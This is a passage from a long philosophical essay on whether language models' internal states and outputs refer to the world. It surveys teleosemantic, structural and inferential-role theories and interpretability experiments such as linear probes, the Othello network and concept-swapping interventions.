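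Baggio and Murphy also reject the notion of reference on which the whole argument rests. Following the British philosopher Peter Strawson, they hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. The ants' trail and a friend's text message give a reader the same shapes, and they say the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind only the message. But if a virus on the phone composed the message, a reader who thinks a friend sent it is mistaken, so how the message was produced must matter too. Baggio and Murphy seem to accept this when they say that the friend has said something only if he meant to.

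They do see a drawback to denying that a model's words refer. If "Peano" in a chatbot's answer refers to nobody, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under a reader's interpretation, which makes it harder to fault machine-written text for being false. They suggest that the characters a language model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of the speech community. It is unclear how this would help, because a character's intentions, like Hamlet's, exist only in the story.

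### Libraries and photocopiers

One can also hold that a language model's words mean something even if the model has no intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology" like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this view and then look for its limits. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name also refers to the poet in every printed copy. It would still refer to him in a copy made by accident, when a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald call the copy's meaning derivative.

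A language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning. They start with simpler programs, one of which picks single words at random from human texts. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they don't count the result as a sentence, because only luck put the words in that order. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program preserved the structure of the original. Preserving grammar isn't always enough, since some grammatical sentences make no sense. They argue that language models preserve intelligibility. The models produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

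Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on texts in that language would end up with the same parameters and produce the same strings, so they conclude that it responds to statistics and not to intelligibility. But the same reasoning would imply that photocopies lack meaning, since a photocopier would make the same copy of a page in either language, and they accept that photocopies have the meaning of the original. Their stronger argument is that a copy keeps its meaning because the copier hardly alters the text, whereas a language model rearranges it.

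If Lederman and Mahowald are right about derivative meaning, people can call a chatbot's statement about Peano false without pretending that somebody asserted it. But, as with Grindrod's account, it would not follow that the chatbot thinks about Peano, any more than a photocopier thinks about Shakespeare when it copies his plays. Lederman and Mahowald complain that Mandelkern and Linzen often switch between asking whether words refer and asking whether a speaker refers, and perhaps only a speaker's reference requires beliefs and desires.

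### A name that the model coins

Lederman and Mahowald think that the library view has trouble explaining names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Probably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited this reference from the training texts. A purer case would be a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this, and leave it to others to test how reliably.

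They consider four places where human intentions might still give the name its reference:

- **The raters who helped to train the model.** But models without that training can probably do the task too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer's maker can intend its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.
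- **The user who wrote the prompt.** But a random program could have produced the same prompt by chance.
- **The readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising idea, but it has to explain why words that the wind blows into sand don't mean anything.

Defenders of the library view could also appeal to Kripke, who allowed people to introduce a name by a description. The words that describe Marion Starlight are old ones with derivative meanings, and together they fit Robespierre. The user had asked for a new name for a real person, which may be enough to make "Marion Starlight" a name for whoever fits the description. Defenders would then have to accept that the same text would not refer to Robespierre if the prompt had come about by chance, but that seems a minor drawback.

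Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. If that is the best explanation, the meaning of a word is evidence about the machine after all, because an intention is itself about something. Researchers could test this explanation by restarting the model many times just after it has said that Marion Starlight was born in the 18th century. If the model had Robespierre in mind from the start, it should go on to describe him each time. If some of the continuations describe Danton or Marie Antoinette, the model had not yet chosen anyone. If they all describe Robespierre, that would favour an intention, though he might also just be the most probable way to continue.

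## Functions acquired by selection or learning

If a model had Robespierre in mind when it invented "Marion Starlight", one of its internal states was about him, and such a state can be wrong about him. Purely causal theories have trouble explaining how any state can be wrong. Teleosemantics, a family of theories developed in the 1980s, explains error through functions.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Animals still have hearts because pumping helped past animals survive, not because of the thumping. On the usual account, this makes pumping the heart's function and thumping a side effect. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, because the function depends on the history of hearts, not on what a particular heart can do. If brain states have functions too, they can also fail to perform them.

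### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Suppose that one state of its brain, the snap signal, triggers the tongue. Teleosemantics then explains the frog's mistake as follows:

1. In ancestral frogs, the snap signal usually occurred when there was a fly in reach.
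2. The snap then fed the frog, and well-fed frogs left more offspring.
3. Natural selection therefore preserved the mechanism behind the signal because the signal went with flies.
4. So the signal has the function of indicating flies.
5. When a pellet sets it off, the signal fails to perform its function, and the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

Pellets cause the signal just as flies do, but the theory can leave them out of the signal's content because they played no part in preserving the signal.

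The problem is in step 4, because the signal accompanied food and small dark moving things as well as flies, and the history in steps 1 to 3 is the same under each description. If the signal means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right about the pellet. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* names this indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories.

Millikan determines what the frog's signal means by looking at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. Here the consumer is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. It has done this only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the signal means "frog food". One advantage of her theory is that the signal need not have been reliable, only right often enough for the frogs to benefit.

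But explaining content by benefit can give strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and happen to escape the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Since only the escape helped them survive, Millikan's theory implies that the state means something like "no predators here" and that no kimu ever represents red. Millikan accepts this. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would run eagerly to it.

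The philosopher Karen Neander looked instead at what produces the signal. On her view, the signal represents small dark moving things because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to them. This fits how scientists explain vision, as a process that picks up visible features before hidden ones, such as being nutritious. The drawback is that the frog makes no mistake about the pellet. It would make one only if, say, a damaged retina set off the signal when nothing was moving.

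Dretske relied on learning to explain what a state is about. He discussed sea bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them down towards mud without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. This would be an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is only to indicate magnetic north. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state is definitely about a distant thing only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then the state could not be about a fixed list of nearer signs instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a fixed list.

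Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about such indeterminacy, since theories of content are meant to help scientists explain behaviour. That is reasonable for a frog, because not much depends on whether it sees food or small dark things. But when people ask whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text, they are asking which of two such descriptions is correct.

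### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on with his work. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics none of its states has a function or is about anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among the philosophers challenged by the intuition that this conclusion must be wrong.

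Defenders usually accept the consequence. They compare their theory with the chemical account of water, by which a clear liquid that we take for water may turn out to be something else. Davidson himself denied that the duplicate had thoughts. Still, it is hard to believe that Swampman steps out of the way of a bus without in any sense seeing it.

The example counts only against the claim that a history of selection or learning is *necessary* for aboutness. Such a history could still be sufficient, and a teleosemantic argument that a machine has aboutness requires only sufficiency.

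### What training preserves

Language models have a history that looks relevant. The initial training on text aims to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the parameters, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over the T tokens of a text. After each batch of text, the algorithm changes the parameters by the rule

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The rule therefore moves every parameter in the direction that would have made the actual text more probable.

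Suppose that people have written thousands of short reports about a lamp. Each begins with the lamp off, lists some flips of the switch and ends with "so now the lamp is on" or "so now the lamp is off". A small network has an internal state s, which is +1 after an odd number of flips and −1 after an even number. A parameter w determines how strongly s affects the last word:

p("on") = 1 / (1 + e^(−ws)).

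At first w is 0, so the network ignores s and gives each word a probability of 0.5. The loss on the last word is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the report is correct, the gradient with respect to w is −0.5, and with η = 1 the rule raises w to 0.5. The correct word then gets a probability of 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. One more update raises the probability to 0.71. If s had depended on something irrelevant, such as the length of the writer's name, updates would have lowered w about as often as they raised it, and w would have stayed near 0. Once the output depends on s, mistakes in s increase the loss, so the rule also adjusts the parameters that compute s to make s more accurate.

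The network thus comes to use s because s correlates with the right word, much as frogs kept the snap signal because it correlated with flies. The network wasn't selected from a breeding population, as the frogs were, but teleosemantics doesn't require natural selection. Dretske accepted conditioning as a source of functions, and Justin Garson has argued that a process can produce functions just by retaining some things and not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on which processes can produce functions.

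If training gives a network's states functions, examining the finished network can't show what those functions are. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would produce the same sentences, but they hold that its states would represent nothing until further training gave them functions. Evidence about functions has to come from the training record, which developers can keep in far more detail than anyone has for the evolution of frogs.

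### Tracking the lamp or predicting the report

The state s correlates with both the lamp being on and the word "on", which always occur together as long as every report is correct. But suppose the writers lose count after ten flips and write "on" every time after that. After twelve flips the lamp is off, but the loss penalizes a network that predicts "off". A state that tracked the writers' mistakes would produce a lower loss than one that tracked the lamp.

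This favours the view that the function of state s is only to predict text. On Millikan's theory, the consumer of s is the part of the network that turns it into a prediction, and this part succeeded when s matched the next word, whether or not the lamp was on. On Neander's theory, s represents what its producer responds to, which is the word "flip" in the report. Dretske's idea about learning gives more support to the view that s represents the lamp, if the network can learn many ways of telling that the lamp is on, from "she pressed the switch" to "the room lit up". But Loewer's objection applies with more force here than to animals, because a language model's parameters usually stop changing long before people stop using the model.

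Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can have functions beyond its immediate one of predicting text. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A network could memorize the descriptions, but it needs fewer parameters if it works out the situation and predicts the words from that. Training therefore pushes a network to develop states that track what the text is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière present this as the more controversial of their two arguments and expect it to hold only in limited domains such as board games, where strict rules determine which moves can come next.

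Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping helped animals to leave offspring. In the same way, tracking the lamp could be a function of s because it helped s to predict the text. The writers who lose count are still a problem, since their reports train the network to stop tracking the lamp. Training on those reports leaves a state that tracks what the writers would say, or perhaps what they believe about the lamp. A state that tracked their beliefs would already be about something other than text.

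### Ratings, tests and robots

Later training can depend directly on the state of the world. In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simple case where judges compare answers only for factual accuracy. An internal state then persists because it helps the model to say what is true. If the judges in the lamp example can see the lamp, they will prefer "off" after twelve flips, and the updates will now make the answer that matches the reports less probable.

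This is their main argument that the states of some language models are about the world. It doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that sometimes produces made-up claims can still have states whose function is to track facts, and its failures then count as errors.

Grindrod objects that such a minor procedure is unlikely to determine whether language models have intentionality, since it isn't what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being about something are separate matters. They are right, since a frog's states can be about something without being impressive. A late stage of training could also plausibly change what a state is for, just as penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight. A state that training first kept because it predicted text could acquire a new function once later training keeps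 it for its accuracy.

The weak point is the judges, who reward what they believe to be true and often what sounds confident or agreeable. If they lose count while reading the reports, as the writers did, training will select for states that track the judges' opinion of the lamp. Ratings can establish a function of tracking the facts only to the extent that the judges check the facts. The frog's case doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since a frog that swallows a pellet goes unfed whatever anyone thinks.

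Automatic checks come closer to this, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. When developers reward a model for working code, they select states that track how programs behave, which is a narrow kind of fact about the world. Robots could widen the range of facts, but only if their success affects the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot. The robot's results never change the model's parameters, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. They are also doubtful about CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, because it needed to track things in the world only as far as that helped with the matching.

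In newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, developers train a single model on images together with the robot's position and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) say that some internal states in these systems survive because they help the robot bring about a certain result. They add that what these states represent may not match any human concept. A state could track a feature of the world that is useful for prediction or reward but that people have no word for.

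### Grindrod on words and states

Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's output can have meaning even if the model does not meet the conditions for *mental* intentionality, because its words belong to a language that existed before the model did. He draws on Millikan's theory and on the British philosopher Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names. On this view, a chatbot's sentence "The lamp is off" can have meaning even if none of the chatbot's internal states are about the lamp. If the lamp is on, the sentence is false, whatever the chatbot's training selected for.

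*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects to ascribing mental properties because Millikan's theory is neutral on whether a model intentionally connects words with the world. Grindrod can accept this, because his claim is only about words.

### Whether the functions belong to the designers

Engineers choose the loss function, the training texts and the instructions for the raters. One could therefore argue that a model's states get any functions they have from people, and that the model's intentionality is derived. This would be a serious problem for teleosemantics, because functions that depend on somebody's intentions cannot explain original intentionality.

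Some philosophers trace the functions to people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's output can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true sentences in answer to questions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) extends this idea to internal states. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it does to help. Hurshman had argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers who don't know what the components do. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so forming plates was the minerals' function.

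The paper's main argument for using these functions instead of ones based on training is that researchers who look inside a model usually want to know how it does its present job. That is a good reason for engineers to describe components this way, but it doesn't show that components lack functions based on training, because a component can have one function from its current use and another from its history. If current use were the only source of functions, a state's content could change whenever the owner put the model to a new use, as with Dennett's drinks machine in Panama.

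Those who think a model's functions are its own can reply that training resembles evolution in the relevant way: it keeps states because of what they do. Engineers set up the training process, but they didn't choose the state that tracks the lamp. Shepherds decided for centuries which sheepdogs would breed, and no one concludes that a sheepdog sees sheep only in a derived sense. The reply shows that human involvement in a state's history doesn't by itself make the state's content depend on human interpretation.

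Food matters to a dog whether or not the shepherd cares, but nothing obviously matters to a language model, whose success is whatever its developers decided to reward. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that only organisms achieve grounding, by encountering a world that matters to them. This would exclude present language models, but it adds to teleosemantics the requirement that things matter to the system. Natural selection can give a bacterium's magnets a function even though, as far as anyone knows, nothing matters to a bacterium.

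Without some such requirement, aboutness becomes very common. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a set speed, until their internal states guide them successfully. He asks how a language model is different. One could answer that it differs only in degree, and that both have states that represent something. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model's states to cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without understanding anything about them.

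## Internal structure, and experiments inside language models

A speed controller of the kind Kryszak describes has one internal quantity that rises and falls with a machine's speed. A street map also corresponds to something outside it, but through the arrangement of its parts. If the station lies between the river and the market on the map, it lies between them in the town, so a visitor can work out a route that nobody has described to her. Some philosophers think that states in a brain or a machine represent things in the same way, so that a state stands for a place because of its position among other states.

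Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives an exact condition for such a match. Take a set of internal states with a relation V between them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H between them. The two correspond if some function f assigns a thing to each state so that, for every pair of states,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a map, V might be "is above" and H might be "is north of". One dot is then above another exactly when the first dot's town is north of the second's.

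### Newman's objection

The British mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that matches of this sort are very easy to find. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know at most the structure of the external world. Suppose a network has three internal vectors, whose first numbers are 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

1. Assign Paris, Lyon and Marseille to the vectors in that order. One vector has a lower first number than another exactly when its city is further north, so the vectors match the cities.
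2. Now assign three cups of tea instead, one full, one half full and one nearly empty. One vector has a lower first number than another exactly when its cup is fuller, so the vectors match the cups equally well.
3. If the cups are all equally full, define a relation by listing the pairs: the first cup has it to the second and third, and the second has it to the third. The vectors match the cups again.

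Newman argued that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has the right number of members. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, denies that this makes Russell's claims about the world uninformative. But if matching a structure were enough to be about it, the three vectors would be as much about the cups as about the cities.

One could rule out the third step by allowing only natural relations, such as distance or temperature, and requiring a richer structure than a simple order. Nobody will find 40,000 cups that happen to be arranged like 40,000 towns. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) reports that language models' representations of words come to resemble the patterns in human brain scans as the models get larger. It also maintains that Newman's objection does not apply to this finding, which seems right,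 since the two sets of measurements might have failed to match. But even a surprising match is not enough to make one thing about another. A street plan of Lyon matches a tracing of itself better than it matches Lyon, but the plan is not about the tracing.

A theory based on structure alone also has trouble explaining error. A map of France that puts Lyon south of Marseille is inaccurate, but it perfectly matches a possible country whose towns are arranged that way. If a map represented whatever it matched best, this one would be an accurate map of that country rather than an inaccurate map of France.

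### Using the match

The usual fix is to require that the system *use* the match. A driver reaches Marseille because the distances on her map correspond to distances in France. The cups don't help explain how she got there, however well they match. If the map is wrong, she gets lost in France, which is a reason to call it a bad map of France.

Artiga argues that this requirement can still be too weak. Some crickets have a cell that fires fast when it receives the ultrasound of a hunting bat and slowly otherwise. One can map the relation between the two firing rates (one is, say, 50 times the other) onto a relation between the two kinds of sound, and the cricket escapes because the cell is in the right state at the right time. So the cell seems to use a structural match, although it is only a detector. A stricter version requires the system to use the *relations* between its states, which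 the driver does when she compares two distances but the cricket never does. Artiga doubts that even the stricter versions will pick out a single important kind of representation, because whatever makes the cases they pick out important may come entirely from the extra conditions and not from the structural match.

Language models at least have machinery for using such relations. At each layer, attention heads compare the vector for the current token with the vectors for earlier tokens by taking their dot product, a kind of multiplication that gives a large number when two vectors point the same way. The results determine how much each earlier token affects the current one. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a relation between vectors represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it, and that attention heads supply such operations.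 Older recurrent networks, which compress a whole text into one vector, had no equivalent.

A model's states may match the structure of the world without the model exploiting that match. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that a match has to be exploited before it can give a model's states content, and treats whether this happens as an open empirical question. It is also hard in principle to say which match a model exploits. A driver succeeds by arriving in Marseille, but a model trained on text succeeds by predicting words. Sentences about French cities have much the same structure as the cities themselves, because people who knew the geography wrote them, so the model may be exploiting a match with the text rather than with the cities.

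### Meaning as a role in inference

According to a related family of theories, a state gets its content from its role in inference. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) illustrates this with postage stamps. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones instead of paper. We would recognize both as stamps because their users pay for them and attach them to letters for delivery. Piantadosi and Hill infer that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its connections with payment, letters and delivery, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

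If they are right, a model trained only on text can acquire a good deal of meaning, since text is full of evidence about how concepts are connected. They compare this to working out gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention a mathematical result that sometimes makes it possible to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of one of them, and they suggest that text is a similarly partial record of human thought. They cite a 2021 experiment in which a model trained only on text had arranged colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged.

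On their view, what a model's states mean depends on how those states relate to one another, so nobody can work it out from the training objective or the type of network. If that is right, Keshet's argument and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument rely on the wrong evidence, because both start from how language models are built and trained.

But a version of Newman's objection applies to the idea that a symbol's role inside the system fixes its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill write that a symbol AND means conjunction only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a circuit's output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. The circuit computes "and" if high stands for "true", but if high stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the circuit computes "or". The relations between its states fit both readings equally well. Similarly,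 "water" had the same connections with rivers and thirst on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth, but referred to different substances.

One answer is to extend a state's role outside the system, so that it includes the state's causes and effects in the world. Another is to add a second factor that fixes reference. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, reports that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick takes the second approach, using a causal theory. Both answers bring back the question of which connections with the world are the right ones.

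Pavlick also thinks researchers should study language models, and not rely on thought experiment alone, to settle whether the models have the right kind of representations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers who work on language software agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Most of the evidence from inside such models has appeared since that survey.

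### Reading a state and changing it

An internal state is a list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a small model that tries to read some property off that list with the formula

y = Wh + b,

where the table of numbers W and the list b are adjustable. Suppose the property is whether the lamp in a report is on. The experimenter runs the network on thousands of reports, records h for each, and adjusts W and b until y indicates whether the lamp was on. She then tests the probe on reports it was not fitted to. If it does well, h carries information about the lamp.

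Harding makes this precise with Shannon's measure of information. The information that h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once h is known. If the lamp is on in half the reports, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A probe whose average loss on new reports is 0.2 bits shows that h removes at least 0.8 bits of it. This is more lenient than Dretske's condition, which requires certainty. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out, informational theories of content explain why anyone who cares about representation should care about probes.

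A probe can mislead in two ways. First, a powerful probe may compute the property from raw material in h instead of finding it there. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that some probes could even learn labels randomly assigned to words. Second, the model may not use the information a probe finds, just as a tree doesn't use the information about old droughts in its rings.

To find out whether the network uses the information, an experimenter changes the state and watches the output. The simplest intervention is

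h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction in the space of possible states, perhaps the one that separates "on" from "off", and α is the strength of the push. If the network now completes the report with "off" where it would have written "on", the direction v matters to the output.

### Harding's conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of internal states represents a property. The states must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for a state to misrepresent the property. She presents these as elements that many theories share, and does not claim that together they define representation.

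She then describes an experiment for each condition. A successful probe establishes the first. For the second, the experimenter removes the information from a state, leaves everything else as it was, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a network that has to continue "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the change. If the experimenter has removed the information that the subject is singular, each should then get about 50 per cent. A shift to 99 per cent "was" would show that the change had disturbed something else.

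Harding's example for the third condition is a network that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that some state treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes that state so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. If the network now accepts the sentence, the state was misrepresenting the word. This goes further than finding that a system fails, because it identifies the state responsible and what that state got wrong.

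It is hard to change one property without changing others, because the same list of numbers carries information about many properties and no experimenter can check them all. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an intervention can also produce the expected effect by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which makes it look as if the network had already been using the direction that was changed.

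*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like Harding's first two but drops the one about misrepresentation, on the ground that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain anything a system does. Dropping it may be acceptable in a checklist for finding representations, but that reason does not justify dropping it from an account of aboutness, because a state that could not be wrong would be only a sign, as smoke is a sign of fire.

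### The Othello network

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2022, using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each turns over any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. The researchers trained a small network of the kind used in language models on 20 million games of random legal moves, each recorded as a list of squares. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but after training only about one in 10,000 of its preferred next moves was illegal. It did nearly as well when a quarter of the possible games were left out of the training data, so it had not simply memorized the games.

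Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong when reading the board position from the network's internal states. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with roughly a quarter for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the internal states so that the probes would read one disc as the other colour. If the network was using this information, its next move should be legal on the altered board, and it nearly always was. The network's list of legal moves differed from the correct list for the altered board by an average of about 0.1 moves with the intervention, compared with 2.7 without it. The intervention worked even for positions that can't arise in a legal game.

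In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the linear probes had failed. The first team had trained them to detect whether each disc was black or white, but the network represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for this property were right more than 99 per cent of the time, and adding a simple vector was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the experimenter tested for the wrong property.

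The network was tiny and was trained only on a game with strict rules. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied how it worked out the board and found many separate rules of thumb, each of which applied to a few squares in particular circumstances. Its states may still represent the board, since a person might also keep track of a game by a jumble of tricks. But most of these games were never played on a board, because a program generated the lists of moves. If the states are about a board, it is an abstract one, and neither Dretske's nor Fodor's theory can easily explain how an abstract board came to cause them.

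### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and fitted linear probes to read off coordinates or dates. They scored each probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. With the largest model, the score was about 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the dates of historical figures, but only about 0.36 for places within New York City.

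The model's states therefore carried a rough map of the world that anyone could read with a single multiplication. But when the researchers left a whole country out of the probe's training, the probe did much worse on that country, which suggests that the probe had supplied some of the geography. They also did few experiments on whether the model *used* the coordinates. The text itself also contains a crude map. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of the 50 largest American cities from newspaper text, in which neighbouring cities tend to appear in similar contexts. The probe study therefore meets Harding's first condition well but barely addresses the second.

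### Concepts shared across languages

Interventions on large commercial models came later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from millions of "features", each active for a recognizable kind of text, and followed how one feature affected another.

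Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features were active for smallness and for the idea of an opposite in all three, while other features depended on the language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

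A defender of Fodor had to suppose that "horse" and "cheval" might produce the same state. Here the words for "small" in three languages did produce much the same state, so that state isn't tied to any one string. However, the researchers said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A circuit in the substitute model may also differ from what the original model does.

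### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger set of interventions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that a model can put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed how a small change in an internal state alters the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction for each token, and they could then see which directions were strong in a particular state. They call the part of the model's states identified this way a workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness.

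One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was strong in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that fitted the replacement 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

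The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the animal swap worked because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the answer "6". Swapping the animals worked only when done earlier in the network than swapping the answers, typically by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This is what one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs.

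They also tested whether different processes could use the same state. They made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts asking for the capital, main language and continent of France, and the model gave the answer for China each time. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Country swaps worked best and number-word swaps worst. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, replacing the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

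Another of their experiments shows why a readout isn't enough. The model read a passage in Spanish and did one of several tasks. The direction for "Spanish" was about equally common in every task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named the language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and could still detect an inserted French sentence. A researcher relying on the readout alone would have concluded that the model used the same state in every task. To continue the text, the model evidently used information about the language stored elsewhere.

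These results meet Harding's second condition better than the earlier studies did, and they suggest how to meet the third. After the swap, the prompt still describes a spider, but the internal state indicates an ant, and the model gives a wrong answer that fits the ant. A false representation should have this effect, although here the experimenters produced it. Harding's test would start from a mistake the model made on its own and fix it by correcting one state.

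The researchers acknowledge that the technique has limits. It finds only concepts that are single tokens, and it captures the workspace only approximately. The part of a state that it picks out never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's states. In the main tests, between 30 and 60 per cent of the swaps failed. In the test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the state.

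### Models that predict without the map

Other experiments have found that networks can predict well without a coherent internal picture of what they are predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible. But a network that has a map should also allow the same continuations after two different routes that end at the same corner. Networks trained on efficient routes did so only about a tenth of the time. When the researchers reconstructed a map from a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. When they forced detours on about one turn in a hundred, roughly a third of the routes failed.

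Yet a probe could read the taxi's current position from these networks' states about nine times in ten. The networks had this information but didn't use it as someone with a map would. This is the clearest reason not to infer a map from a successful probe. The training data also made a large difference. Networks trained on random wandering did much better, as did the Othello network trained on random games, while one trained on championship games did badly.

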